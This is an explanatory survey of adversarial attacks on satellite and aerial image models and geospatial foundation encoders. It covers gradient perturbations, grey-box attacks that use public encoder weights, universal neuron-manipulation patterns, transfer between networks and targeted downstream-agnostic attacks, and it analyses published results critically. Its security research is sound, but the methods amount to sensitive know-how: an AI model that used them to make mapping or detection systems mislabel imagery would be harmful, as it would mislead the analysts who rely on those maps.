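# Adversarial robustness of remote-sensing and geospatial foundation models

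## Satellite and aerial imagery, pretrained encoders and adversarial perturbations

Remote sensing is the measurement of the Earth's surface from a distance, usually with cameras and radars on satellites and aircraft. Neural networks now do much of the analysis of these images, such as mapping crops and floods, outlining buildings and detecting ships. Over the last few years, research groups have moved from single-task networks towards geospatial foundation models. They pretrain these models on large amounts of overhead imagery, and users then adapt them to many tasks with little further training.

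Adversarial robustness is a network's resistance to input changes chosen to make it err, which can be very small. Xu, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing*, show an aerial photograph of an aeroplane that AlexNet, an early image classifier, labels "runway" with high confidence after an alteration invisible to the eye. Researchers have long known that ordinary classifiers of overhead images can fail in this way. It is a newer question whether geospatial foundation models share this weakness, and whether an attacker can use a different, public network to work out the changes that will fool them. Much of the answer depends on where a model's weights came from.

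### What a pixel value measures

An attack of this kind alters the numbers in an image file, so it matters what those numbers represent. An ordinary optical image records sunlight reflected by the ground in red, green and blue bands, and stores one brightness value per band for each pixel, commonly a whole number from 0 to 255. The sensor is passive, meaning it emits no signal of its own, so it needs daylight and a view unobstructed by cloud. Optical images from aircraft and the better commercial satellites resolve details well under a metre across, enough to show individual vehicles. They also resemble everyday photographs more than any other overhead data, which is why developers can feed them to a network trained on photographs without changing its input layer.

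Multispectral imagery adds bands that the eye cannot see. *A Genealogy of Foundation Models in Remote Sensing* (Lane and Karimzadeh, 2025) uses the example of Sentinel-2, a European satellite mission with free data that records 13 bands, from visible light to the short-wave infrared, at 10 to 60 metres per pixel. Even at 10 metres, a car fills less than a tenth of a pixel. Each pixel value is a reflectance, the fraction of incoming sunlight that returns in that band. The Level-1C product gives reflectance at the top of the atmosphere, including the effect of haze, while the Level-2A product estimates reflectance at the ground and drops one band. Most of the Sentinel-2 models that the paper reviews are trained on Level-1C. The extra bands carry information about vegetation, moisture and burned ground, but an attacker can also alter the infrared bands without changing the true-colour picture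 on an analyst's screen.

Thermal sensors record the heat radiation a surface emits, at wavelengths of roughly 8 to 14 micrometres. Each pixel value is a radiance, which software converts into an apparent temperature. Thermal imaging works at night but not through thick cloud, and a warm engine can stand out against cold ground. Apparent temperature depends on the material as well as the heat, so bare metal often looks colder than it is. The encoders discussed below are trained mainly on reflected light and radar, and tests on them provide little evidence about thermal images.

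Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends microwave pulses to the ground and measures the strength of the echoes, so it works at night and through cloud. It combines the echoes received along the satellite's flight path to obtain the resolution of a much larger antenna. Each pixel value depends on the roughness, geometry and electrical properties of the surface, and on polarisation, the orientation of the wave when it leaves and when it returns. In VV the wave is sent and received vertically, while in VH it is sent vertically and received horizontally. Rough water and vertical surfaces show up well in VV, and forest canopies in VH. Lane and Karimzadeh use the example of sea ice, which is bright in an optical image whatever its age, whereas radar separates thin first-year ice from thicker old ice by differences in salt and air bubbles. A radar image is stored as a grid, like a photograph, but its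 pixels measure different properties, so an attack designed for one may not work on the other.

### Encoders, heads and pretraining

The reusable part of a foundation model is its encoder, which turns an image x into a vector of features, z = E(x). For a new task, the user adds a head h, and the prediction becomes h(E(x)). Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Plasticity-Inspired Multimodal Foundation Model for Earth Observation*, use three methods to adapt an encoder to a new task. Linear probing freezes the encoder and trains a single linear layer on top. Partial fine-tuning also freezes the encoder but trains a larger head, such as a decoder that labels every pixel. Full fine-tuning updates all the weights. On RESISC-45, a set of aerial scenes in 45 classes, the larger version of their model DOFA reached 91.9% accuracy with a frozen encoder and 97.8% after full fine-tuning.

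That gap is not the general rule. *PANGAEA* (Marsocci, Jia and colleagues, 2024) tested geospatial foundation models on 11 datasets and found no strong overall advantage for full fine-tuning over a frozen encoder. Many users therefore have good reason to freeze the encoder, which takes less compute. But if that encoder is public, an attacker can download the exact weights they use. The head is the user's own, and it need not be small. For one family of encoders in *PANGAEA*, the segmentation decoder and other trainable parts held 30.9 million of the 53.5 million parameters.

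Encoders learn their features in pretraining, mostly without labels. Masked reconstruction hides part of an image and trains the network to restore it. The masked autoencoder, the usual version in remote sensing, cuts the image into square patches and removes about 75% of them at random. The encoder processes only the remaining patches, and a small decoder predicts the missing pixels from the encoder's output. The share removed is high because, with fewer gaps, the network could fill in each one from neighbouring patches. Training minimises the squared difference between predicted and true values, and developers discard the decoder afterwards.

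Contrastive learning trains a network on pairs of views of the same scene, pulling their feature vectors together and pushing them away from the vectors of other scenes in the batch. With photographs, the two views are random crops or recolourings of one picture. Satellites also provide natural pairs. SeCo matches images of one place in different seasons, while CROMA matches radar and optical images of the same place and combines this with masked reconstruction. The choice of pairs determines what the features ignore. As Lane and Karimzadeh observe, an encoder that treats summer and winter alike suits land-cover maps, but it may work poorly for a task that depends on the seasonal difference. Distillation, a related method, trains a student encoder to reproduce the features of a teacher.

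Image-text pairing replaces the second view with a caption. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on image-caption pairs from the web, has one encoder for images and one for text. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *RemoteCLIP*, write out the loss. For image i in a batch, with image vector zᵢ, caption vectors tⱼ and a scaling constant τ, the image-to-text half is

ℓᵢ = −log [ exp(zᵢ·tᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(zᵢ·tⱼ / τ) ]

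and a mirror-image term goes from text to image. The loss falls when an image lies close to its own caption and far from the others. A model of this type can classify without any trained head: the user writes out the class names, encodes them as text, and picks the name whose vector lies nearest to the image's. An attacker who has both encoders and can guess the class names then holds practically the whole classifier.

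None of these objectives includes adversarial perturbations. Training with random crops, colour shifts and missing patches may make features more stable under similar changes, but it never searches for the most harmful small change, and there is no reason to assume that it produces resistance to one.

### Models by the origin of their weights

A perturbation computed on one network is more likely to mislead another if the two share weights, or at least derive from the same earlier model, so it helps to group the models by origin before reading any results about them.

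The first group adds only a new head to a general-purpose encoder pretrained on everyday photographs, traditionally those in ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled images. This approach can work well on satellite and aerial imagery. Liu and colleagues report that in OpenAI's own evaluation, a linear layer on CLIP features reached 98.1% on EuroSAT, a Sentinel-2 land-cover set, and 94.9% on RESISC-45, ahead of the 11 other vision models in the comparison.

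In the second group, developers take a general-purpose encoder and train it further on overhead images. RemoteCLIP continues the training of CLIP on about 165,000 captioned overhead images. CLIP models are usually first trained on several hundred million image-caption pairs or more, so the additional data are less than a thousandth of the original. The smaller version of SkyCLIP, the model in *SkyScript* (2023), starts from weights trained on LAION-2B, a web-scale set of captioned images, and the larger version starts from OpenAI's CLIP weights. GeoRSCLIP appears to belong here too, since *Survey of Multimodal Geospatial Foundation Models* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an extension of CLIP to geospatial images with the architecture unchanged. GeoChat, a chat model for overhead images, joins a language model to a CLIP image encoder. If only the language side was trained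 on overhead data, an attacker faces an unaltered CLIP encoder, and GeoChat belongs in the first group.

The third group consists of encoders pretrained on satellite data, though their training can also draw on ordinary photographs. DOFA, for example, trains by masked reconstruction on five sensors spanning optical, radar and hyperspectral (hundreds of narrow bands) imagery, but Xiong and colleagues also train its features to match those of a frozen teacher pretrained on ImageNet. Before that, they train the component that generates DOFA's first-layer weights to copy the teacher's first layer. DOFA therefore learns partly from an ImageNet encoder, though it does not simply reuse one. *MAESTRO* (2025) provides a cleaner contrast by comparing DINO-v2, a general-purpose encoder, with a version of the same architecture pretrained on three-band Maxar satellite images. A pair like that would let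 an experimenter vary the pretraining data and little else.

| Model | General-purpose weights in its history | Overhead training data | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet network or CLIP with a new head | The whole encoder | For the head only | General-purpose |
| GeoChat | CLIP image encoder | Overhead images with instructions | General-purpose if the encoder stayed frozen |
| RemoteCLIP | CLIP | About 165,000 captioned images | Further trained |
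| SkyCLIP | LAION-2B or OpenAI CLIP weights, by size | SkyScript image-text pairs | Further trained |
| GeoRSCLIP | CLIP; exact checkpoint unconfirmed | Overhead image-text pairs | Further trained |
| DOFA | ImageNet teacher | 8.08 million patches, five sensors | Satellite-pretrained, with ImageNet influence |
| Prithvi | Unconfirmed | 1 TB of harmonised Landsat and Sentinel-2 images | Satellite-pretrained |
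| SatMAE | Unconfirmed | Sentinel-2 images of the fMoW set | Satellite-pretrained |
| CROMA | Unconfirmed | 3 million Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 patches | Satellite-pretrained |

The starting weights of Prithvi, CROMA and SatMAE are unconfirmed. Marsocci and colleagues list the images used to train Prithvi and CROMA, and Xiong and colleagues do so for SatMAE, but an encoder trained only on satellite data can still start from an ImageNet checkpoint. Until someone checks the starting weights, a perturbation that transfers from an ImageNet network to one of these three might do so because the two networks derive from the same weights or because all such networks share a weakness.

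### Perturbations, budgets and what the attacker knows

An adversarial perturbation δ is an array of the same shape as the image x, optimised so that the model errs on x + δ. The budget ε limits its size. In the most common version, no value may change by more than ε, written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. For an image scaled from 0 to 1, a budget of 8/255 means that each colour value changes by at most 8 steps out of 255. For other sensors, the meaning of the same number depends on how the developer scaled the reflectances, and radar values are often in decibels, where adding 1 multiplies the echo power by about 1.26.

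Xu and colleagues give the standard way of finding δ, projected gradient descent. With L the model's loss, θ its weights, y the true label and α a step size, the attacker starts from δ⁰ = 0 and repeats

δⁱ⁺¹ = Proj[ δⁱ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x + δⁱ, y)) ]

Each step computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel value, moves every value by α in the direction that raises the loss, and then applies Proj, which clips any perturbation entry that exceeds the budget and any pixel value outside its valid range. Despite the word "descent" in its name, the method performs gradient ascent, because it raises the loss. The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) takes a single step of size ε. It is quick but weak, because the direction that raises the loss at the start of the step may no longer do so by the end. In a targeted attack, which aims for one particular wrong label, the attacker instead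 lowers the loss for that label. A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern that causes errors on many images, so the attacker doesn't need to know the image in advance.

Computing the gradient requires access to a model, and Xu and colleagues distinguish two levels of access. A white-box attacker has the structure, the parameters and the training data, while a black-box attacker has only the outputs. This distinction omits the case of most interest for foundation models, the grey-box attacker, who has the public encoder but not the user's head. Such an attacker cannot compute the victim's loss, but can push the features as far as the budget allows by maximising ‖E(x + δ) − E(x)‖. The prediction changes only if some of that displacement falls in a direction to which the unknown head responds.

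Young, Gabtraupov and colleagues (2026), in *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?*, rated the public releases of 89 models between October 2025 and January 2026. Their seven criteria assess how well the models serve ecologists and do not include robustness, but the ratings show how many encoders are available to attackers. No pretrained weights were available for 26 of the models. Of the other 63, 62 were open and one, Google's AlphaEarth, was closed. Developers can use AlphaEarth through Google's platform but cannot inspect it. A sensible default is therefore to assume that an attacker has grey-box access, including the encoder, to any system built on a published geospatial foundation model. A defender who relies on secrecy has to keep the head secret or fine-tune the encoder, and then show that this helps. The 26 models without public weights are harder to attack directly, but only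 their developers can use them. Young and colleagues also found no documented method for estimating uncertainty in any of the 63, so the releases as shipped give users no warning when a model errs under attack.

An attacker without the victim's encoder can still compute δ on a surrogate, a model the attacker has, and apply it to the victim. A perturbation transfers if it succeeds on a model other than the one used to compute it. Xu and colleagues report that perturbations computed on AlexNet also degraded deeper classifiers of overhead scenes, to varying degrees. Modern attacks often optimise against several surrogates at once so that δ does not depend on the quirks of one. *GeoThreat* (2026), an attack on vision-language models for remote sensing, includes this ensemble step.

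Attack success rates from different papers are seldom comparable because papers define success differently. Xu and colleagues define the rate as the share of adversarial examples that produce an incorrect prediction. By that definition, if a classifier is 90% accurate and the experimenter counts all images, a perturbation that does nothing scores 10%. Some papers count only images the model got right before the attack, and some require a particular wrong answer. For a chat model, the test may be whether the text mentions some object.

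### Why small changes add up

The linear case shows how a change that nobody can see may overturn a decision. Let the model be a single score, s = w·x, the sum of all pixel values, each multiplied by its own weight. Adding δ changes the score by w·δ. Since no entry of δ exceeds ε in size,

|w·δ| ≤ Σⱼ |wⱼ| |δⱼ| ≤ ε Σⱼ |wⱼ|

so the shift is at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The attacker reaches this limit with δⱼ = ε · sign(wⱼ): raise every value with a positive weight, lower every value with a negative one. (Pixels already at the end of their range cannot move all the way, so the real maximum may be slightly lower.)

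An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three bands has 150,528 values. If the weights average 0.001 in absolute size, their absolute values sum to about 150.5. With ε set to 8/255, or 0.0314, no pixel value changes by more than about 3% of its range, but the score can move by 0.0314 × 150.5, or about 4.7. In a two-class logistic classifier, that is enough to raise an image's score from −2 to 2.7, which raises the predicted probability that it contains an aircraft from 12% to 94%.

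Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If each entry of δ has magnitude ε but a random sign, and all weights have size 0.001, the contributions mostly cancel. The typical shift is then ε times the square root of Σⱼ wⱼ², or about 0.012. The optimised pattern produces a shift 388 times as large, a factor equal to the square root of the number of entries in δ. A model can therefore tolerate heavy sensor noise and still fail against a faint pattern computed for it.

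More bands add more terms to the sum, so with 13 bands and the same average weight, the maximum shift in the example rises to about 20. Training usually makes individual weights smaller when there are more of them, however, so the increase in fragility may be less than fourfold. If the overall length of w stays constant, the largest possible shift grows only with the square root of the number of bands, here by a factor of a little over two. Some of the 13 bands are also harder to tamper with than others.

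Over a short enough distance, a deep encoder is approximately linear, with the gradient in place of w. FGSM applies the linear rule once, while projected gradient descent applies it repeatedly, recomputing the gradient each time. Because a deep network is not exactly linear, the formula gives an estimate rather than a guarantee, so in practice robustness is measured experimentally.

### What different experiments can establish

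One successful attack proves that a model is vulnerable at the budget and degree of access tested, but a failed attack proves much less because a better optimiser might have succeeded.

The older and larger part of the literature covers attacks on ordinary classifiers, which are trained from start to finish for one task. These attacks show that overhead scenes offer no natural protection, but not how an encoder pretrained by masked reconstruction on 13 bands behaves. Attacks that go through a general-purpose encoder, such as *Adversarial Neuron Manipulation*, which reaches overhead-image models through ImageNet networks, are direct evidence about the first group in the table. They give reason to suspect that the second group is also vulnerable, but only suggest a hypothesis about the third. A transfer experiment of this kind also needs random noise of equal budget as a control, because noise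 of any sort may cause part of the damage.

The most relevant test is a gradient attack on a satellite-pretrained encoder. *DARN* (2025), a paper about decoders, includes one as a side experiment. It applies FGSM at 8/255 to images before they enter a frozen TerraMind-L, a large encoder pretrained on satellite data, and compares the average performance of two decoders on six GeoBench tasks. Because the attack takes only one step and the results come from a single training run, the experiment can suggest which decoder loses less performance under a weak attack, but it cannot show that either would withstand a stronger one. The average may also hide a large drop on one of the tasks.

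Corruption benchmarks such as REOBench test Earth-observation models on blur, haze and noise that nobody has optimised against the model, so they do not measure adversarial robustness. The factor of 388 in the linear example indicates how much optimised and unoptimised disturbances can differ. Good results on these benchmarks matter because everyone in remote sensing works with imperfect images, but they do not guarantee any level of accuracy under attack. Nearly all of the experiments discussed here also edit the image file after the sensor has produced it. An adversary on the ground, using paint, netting or a radar reflector, cannot set each pixel value separately and must account for the viewing angle, the weather and the time of the satellite's pass. Establishing that threat requires a test with real objects, or at least a simulation of how they would appear to the sensor.

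## Experiments that attack overhead-image models through ImageNet encoders

Many aerial-scene classifiers are built from a frozen ImageNet network with a new last layer. *On the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Transfer Learning in Remote Sensing* (Bai, Tian et al., 2025) measures how much damage a grey-box attacker can do to them. The attacker knows which public network the developer started from, but does not have the new layer, the list of classes, or any of the aerial training images.

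Adversarial Neuron Manipulation produces a universal perturbation, a single pattern that the attacker computes from ordinary photographs and adds to every aerial image. The attack cut the accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network, from above 90% to below 15% on two standard sets of aerial scenes. However, a 2026 study of change detection found that perturbations computed on one network had very little effect on another. Neither study tested a geospatial foundation model, so how far their findings apply to such models depends on why the results differ.

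### Computing the pattern

A neuron, in this attack, is one entry of the feature vector that the encoder passes to the head. ResNet50 has 2,048 of them. Over many images a neuron's values have a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. In the simplest version of the attack, the attacker picks one neuron at random, sets a target value t well above its mean, and searches for the pattern δ that minimises

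L(δ) = average over images x of ( t − φ(x + δ) )²

where φ(x + δ) is the neuron's value on the perturbed image and no entry of δ may exceed 16/255. The search is projected gradient descent, this time with descent in the literal sense, and makes ten passes over 5,000 images from the ImageNet validation set. The formula contains no labels and no head. The same δ has to work on all 5,000 photographs, so it cannot depend on the content of any one of them, which is probably why it still works on pictures taken from the air. Bai and colleagues compared the neuron's values on clean and perturbed images, and the pattern raised its target on aerial scenes much as it had on photographs, while other neurons changed comparatively little.

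One neuron out of 2,048 can decide the outcome if the head is a single linear layer. The score of class c then contains the term w_ck · z_k, the class's weight on neuron k times the neuron's value. Raising the neuron's value by Δ shifts the gap between any two classes a and b by (w_ak − w_bk)Δ, regardless of the image. If Δ is large enough, the model always predicts the class with the largest weight on that neuron. The attacker doesn't know which class that is, but doesn't need to for an untargeted attack.

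The victim's accuracy depends heavily on the choice of t. For neuron 2015 of ResNet50, the mean is 0.2471 and the target one standard deviation higher is 0.4423, so the standard deviation is about 0.195. The victim classified 94.48% of clean images correctly. Accuracy fell to 86.48% with a pattern that held the neuron at its mean, 58.19% at one standard deviation above the mean, and 27.81% at two. (The paper labels this last row as five standard deviations, but its target of 0.6375 corresponds to two.) At ten standard deviations, a target of about 2.2, accuracy was 5.33%. The test evidently used UCM, a set of aerial scenes in 21 equal classes, because these percentages correspond to whole numbers of images in its 1,050-image test half. The 5.33% is close to the 4.8% that a classifier would score by giving every UCM image the same label.

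Higher targets, from 10 to 5,000 standard deviations, left accuracy between 8.76% and 18.38%, although the experimenters also changed the step size and the number of passes for those runs. They chose ten standard deviations. Neuron 2015 is an unusually good choice, because the single-neuron attack left the same network with 20.91% accuracy on UCM when averaged over ten patterns.

### Choosing twelve neurons

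The stronger version of the attack raises 12 neurons at once, each to its own target. It starts from one seed neuron and repeatedly adds the neuron that shares the most information with the set Ω chosen so far, measured by

I(Ω; φ) = ½ ln [ det Σ_Ω · det Σ_φ / det Σ_(Ω∪φ) ]

where each Σ is the covariance matrix of the neurons named in its subscript. For two neurons with correlation ρ this reduces to −½ ln(1 − ρ²), which is zero when they are uncorrelated, 0.14 when ρ is 0.5 and 0.83 when ρ is 0.9. Bai and colleagues recommend mutual information because it can also detect non-linear dependence. Their formula cannot, since it uses nothing but covariances, and it equals the mutual information only if the neurons' values are jointly normal. That is a rough assumption for ResNet50, whose features are never negative: the mean of neuron 2015 lies only 1.3 standard deviations above zero. In effect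 the procedure selects a group of strongly correlated neurons. Neurons that tend to rise together on natural images may simply be easier to raise together with one pattern.

Using the covariance calculation to select neurons adds only about two percentage points to the loss of accuracy. Most of the gain over attacking one neuron comes from attacking more neurons. On UCM, the average loss over four networks was 63.0 points with one neuron, 72.8 with 12 random neurons and 74.7 with 12 selected ones. On AID, a larger set of 10,000 images in 30 classes, the losses were 69.7, 77.5 and 80.0 points.

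### Same weights, same design, different design

The patterns came from ResNet18, ResNet50, VGG11 and VGG19, all convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet. Bai and colleagues made the victim models by retraining the last layer of each ResNet, or the last three layers of each VGG, on half of UCM or AID, and tested them on the other half. They also built victims from EfficientNet B0 and MobileNet V3 Large. The table gives the percentage of test images that each victim classified correctly under the 12-neuron attack, with UCM before the slash and AID after it. Bold marks cases where the attacker had the victim's own encoder.

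| Victim's encoder | No attack | Pattern from ResNet18 | Pattern from ResNet50 | Pattern from VGG11 | Pattern from VGG19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 93.24 / 89.66 | **11.49 / 5.42** | 33.36 / 19.79 | 57.54 / 42.48 | 53.39 / 38.02 |
| ResNet50 | 94.48 / 90.44 | 38.95 / 19.95 | **14.35 / 6.82** | 64.20 / 42.46 | 61.00 / 38.08 |
| VGG11 | 90.76 / 89.80 | 37.61 / 19.50 | 46.33 / 23.09 | **28.28 / 16.14** | 33.39 / 18.90 |
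| VGG19 | 91.33 / 87.40 | 65.67 / 47.40 | 66.03 / 47.65 | 34.69 / 24.14 | **16.84 / 8.93** |
| EfficientNet B0 | 90.29 / 84.98 | 41.42 / 21.20 | 44.66 / 23.00 | 67.06 / 52.03 | 59.40 / 44.63 |
| MobileNet V3 Large | 93.81 / 88.92 | 58.91 / 36.62 | 62.15 / 39.50 | 72.78 / 47.95 | 59.40 / 40.50 |

Attacks did much more damage when the attacker had the victim's own encoder weights, lowering accuracy by an average of 74.7 points on UCM and 80.0 on AID. The average losses were 57.4 and 68.6 points when the two encoders were different sizes of one design (the two ResNets or the two VGGs), and 36.0 and 52.0 points when one was a ResNet and the other a VGG. These averages are calculated from the accuracies in the table. Some of the paper's own averages don't match those accuracies. It prints a loss of 79.49 points for VGG19 on UCM, where 91.33 minus 16.84 is 74.49, and this error raises its UCM average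 to 75.96.

An attacker who guesses the wrong network can therefore still do serious damage, but this doesn't show that a pattern computed on an ImageNet encoder would damage a model pretrained on satellite data. Bai and colleagues say the cross-architecture victims share no training with the surrogates. That is too strong, because all four main networks learned from the same ImageNet photographs and labels, and the two additional victims presumably did too. An encoder trained from random weights on Sentinel-2 reflectances would share neither the photographs nor the labels.

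The size of the retrained part may also matter. With matching encoders, the ResNets, which had one new layer, lost an average of 80.9 points on UCM and 83.9 on AID, while the VGGs, which had three, lost 68.5 and 76.1. A larger head might dampen the effect of a few extreme features, in which case the large decoders often added to geospatial encoders might also reduce the damage. However, the networks differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show that head size caused the difference.

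The study also did not fine-tune a whole encoder or test a transformer, the architecture of most geospatial foundation models. It had no random-noise control, although at 16/255 each value can change by up to 6% of its range. The experimenters chose the target value and the number of neurons by checking the accuracy of victim models, which their attacker is assumed not to see, though a real attacker could train a substitute head on public aerial images and tune on that. They did not test whether the pattern survives shifting or resampling, as it would have to in a system that cuts large scenes into tiles.

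### Change detection, where transfer is weak

Semantic change detection compares two aligned images of the same place from different dates, finds the pixels that changed, and labels each with its land cover before and after. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection*, Yu, Xu and Ghamisi (2026) attacked two convolutional networks, two transformers and two state-space models (a newer design for processing long sequences), all built for this task. Their four datasets range from city scenes at 0.1 metres per pixel to dryland at 30 metres, all in red, green and blue. They measured attack success as the relative drop in an F-score that counts a changed pixel as correct only if the network gets both the change and the land-cover class right.

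With full access to the networks, ten steps of projected gradient descent at a budget of only 2/255 lowered their F-scores, averaged over the datasets, from between 62 and 76 to between 8 and 11, a success rate of 85 to 90%. FGSM, the attack used in *DARN*, had a success rate of only 47 to 60% at the same budget. Random noise had practically no effect, but its standard deviation was 0.5/255, a quarter of the budget, so it was weaker than the attack as well as unoptimised.

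The damage is easy to overlook because an analyst would still see a plausible map of where things had changed, but with the wrong land cover. Under the same attack, the score for locating change fell by only 23 to 32%. Among real changes that the networks still detected, they assigned the wrong land-cover transition in more than 95% of cases on three datasets and in 70 to 91% on the Landsat dataset. The attack also made some networks miss changes. On the cropland dataset, FoBa, a state-space model, missed 44% of the changes it had found in the clean images.

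An attacker needs to alter only one of the two images. Altering the earlier one lowered the networks' scores by 60 to 73%, and altering the later one lowered them by 53 to 70%. In each case the labels for the unaltered image also got worse, because these networks combine features from both images before producing either map. An old image from a trusted archive can therefore still be mislabeled if the newer image has been altered.

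The perturbations rarely transferred between networks. When Yu and colleagues computed the perturbation on one network and applied it to another, the average success rate dropped from 88.11% to 4.43%. At that rate, a network with an F-score of 75 would lose about three points. Transfer was strongest between the two transformers, CPGNet and BGSNet, which use the same type of encoder, PVTv2-B2. The success rate was 26.59% from CPGNet to BGSNet and 12.76% in the other direction. On SECOND, a dataset of urban scenes, the rate from CPGNet to BGSNet reached 53.28%, enough to lower BGSNet's score from 60.67 to about 28. The next highest rates, 10.34% and 11.54%, were between the two state-space models, whose encoders are related but differ in size. Without these two pairs, the average is below 3%.

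### Explaining the difference

As in the table above, a perturbation transfers better the more two networks have in common. The two studies differ in almost every respect, so their agreement does not show that shared weights fully explain the transfer.

| | Adversarial Neuron Manipulation | Change-detection study |
|---|---|---|
| Relation of surrogate to victim | Same frozen encoder, or another ImageNet encoder | Separately trained complete networks |
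| Budget | 16/255 | 2/255 |
| Pattern | One for all images | A new one for each image pair |
| Aim of the optimisation | High values in chosen neurons | Errors in the surrogate's final output |
| Output under attack | One label per image | Labels for every pixel at two dates |
| Reported damage | Accuracy | Relative loss of F-score |

The difference in perturbation budget alone could explain much of the gap. In the linear approximation, a perturbation at 16/255 can change the model's output eight times as much as one at 2/255. A perturbation direction that works well on the surrogate but only partly on the victim may therefore have no visible effect at the smaller budget and a large one at the larger budget. Rerunning the change-detection attack at 16/255 would show how much of the gap remains.

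The best evidence on shared weights comes from everyday photographs. Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, trained 352 classifiers from 21 families of public encoders, using four datasets and four ways of fine-tuning, and compared about 20,000 pairs of surrogate and target. They also tried an attack that uses only the encoder and increases 1 − cos(E(x + δ), E(x)), the angular distance between the features of the clean and the perturbed image. (The gradient of this quantity is zero at δ = 0, so the attacker has to start from a small random perturbation.) The encoder-only attack did more damage than a strong black-box method that queries the victim many times, and nearly as much as a white-box attack. Having the encoder's weights helped the attacker about as much as knowing the fine-tuning method and the dataset. The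 reported success rate counts images the classifier already got wrong, which inflates the absolute numbers but should matter less when comparing attacks.

BGSNet and CPGNet are a weaker case of sharing because they have the same encoder design but different final weights. Their developers trained each encoder as part of a complete network, so the weights would differ even if both began from the same checkpoint. The networks also have the same first author and may share other design choices. Yu and colleagues did not measure how similar the two networks' features or gradients are, and they describe the link between related encoders and transfer only as an association.

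Transfer probably also depends on whether the attacker optimises one universal pattern for many images or a separate perturbation for each. A universal pattern has to exploit something that an encoder does on thousands of images, so it should transfer if other ImageNet encoders do the same thing. A perturbation for a single image can exploit accidental details of one network's response to that image, which makes it stronger on the surrogate but less likely to transfer. Neither study compared the two kinds on the same victim models. In change detection, a network that subtracts one date's features from the other's might partly cancel a pattern that the attacker adds to both images.

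The last difference is between labelling images and labelling pixels. ResNet50 averages its final features over the whole image before classifying, so a pattern that slightly shifts the same neuron at every position adds up to one large shift. A pixel-labelling network keeps the positions separate, so the attacker has to change the labels at thousands of them. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025) compared the two tasks on a single encoder by adding a classification head and a segmentation head to DINOv2, a general-purpose transformer, and allowing perturbations with a typical size of about 1% of the pixel range. Attacks on the classification loss left the outlines in the segmentation map almost unchanged, and attacks on the segmentation loss failed to change the class in three of the six examples shown. Attacks on the features themselves degraded both tasks. Six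 examples are weak evidence, but they suggest that maximising the surrogate's final error, as the change-detection attack did, was a poor choice for transfer.

Yu and colleagues warn against treating their low transfer rates as evidence of security, because they tried no method designed to improve transfer. Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability Reinforcement of Adversarial Attacks for Remote Sensing Image Classification*, attribute poor transfer to the way objects in overhead images often blend into the background. Each classifier therefore comes to depend on its own cues, and an attack overfits to those of the surrogate. Their method repeatedly transforms the image during the attack and uses reinforcement learning to choose the transformations. They report better transfer than earlier methods on two scene datasets, UCM and SIRI-WHU. The 4.43% from change detection is best regarded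 as the result of the simplest attack, which a determined opponent would improve on.

### Attacks that need no knowledge of the task

Adversarial Neuron Manipulation is a downstream-agnostic attack, meaning that the attacker has a pretrained encoder but doesn't know what task it will be used for. An early example of this kind of attack, PAP (2022), raises the activations of an encoder's first layers. *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2023) presents AdvEncoder, which trains a small generator network to output a single universal pattern. The training objective favors patterns that move the features of perturbed images away from those of the originals and that alter fine texture. The texture change is meant to make the unknown task head more likely to respond to the shift in features.

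AdvEncoder attacked ResNet18 encoders from 14 self-supervised training methods at a perturbation budget of 10/255. For the encoders pretrained on ImageNet, the average success rate over eight combinations of attacker's data and downstream data was between 67 and 83%, depending on the training method. In a direct comparison with PAP on one downstream dataset, AdvEncoder's success rate was between 53 and 62% on six encoders. The best variant of PAP came within three points of AdvEncoder on one encoder but reached only half its success rate on another. A visible patch covering 3% of the image was more effective than the perturbation, with average success rates above 90% for most of the ImageNet encoders.

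None of these encoders was a transformer. Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, attack the attention mechanism that transformers use to combine information from different parts of an image. They report damage to classification, captioning, retrieval, segmentation and depth estimation with CLIP and other vision transformers. The transformer design alone is therefore unlikely to protect a geospatial model, although the encoders they tested learned from everyday images.

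All the attacks so far aim for any error at all. An adversary who wants to hide an airfield would prefer a particular error, and without knowing the classes it is not obvious how to ask for one. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, solve this with what they call a threat image, a picture x_t that the attacker picks as an example of the desired answer. A generator G then produces a separate perturbation for each input, and training minimises

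2 · ‖E(x + G(x)) − E(x_t)‖ + ‖G(x)‖

The first term pulls the features of the perturbed image towards those of the threat image, and the second keeps the change small. If the features match, any head will produce the same output for both images, even for classes the attacker doesn't know about. With overhead imagery, the threat image might show empty grassland.

The tests used ten encoders pretrained on CIFAR10, a set of tiny photographs. When the attacker's images resembled those of the downstream task, nearly every perturbed image received the threat image's label. When the match was poorer, with CIFAR10 for the attacker and larger animal photographs for the victim, the average share fell to 61%, and to 21% for the most resistant encoder. About a tenth of the images in a ten-class set already belong to the target class, so the rate would be about 10% even without an attack.

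Replacing the generator with one fixed pattern reduced the average success rate from almost 100% to 76, 35 and 9% on the three downstream sets. A universal pattern is therefore much less effective for a targeted attack, presumably because different images must be moved in different directions to reach the same point. The success of universal patterns on UCM and AID is thus weak evidence of whether an attacker could make an aerial classifier output a chosen class.

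Lei and colleagues also computed perturbations on one encoder and applied them to others with the same architecture and pretraining photographs but a different training method, and therefore different weights. Excluding white-box cases, the average rate was between 56 and 81%, depending on the surrogate, while individual pairs ranged from under 4% to almost 100%. Perturbations can therefore transfer without shared weights, but the attacker then cannot easily predict which models they will fool.

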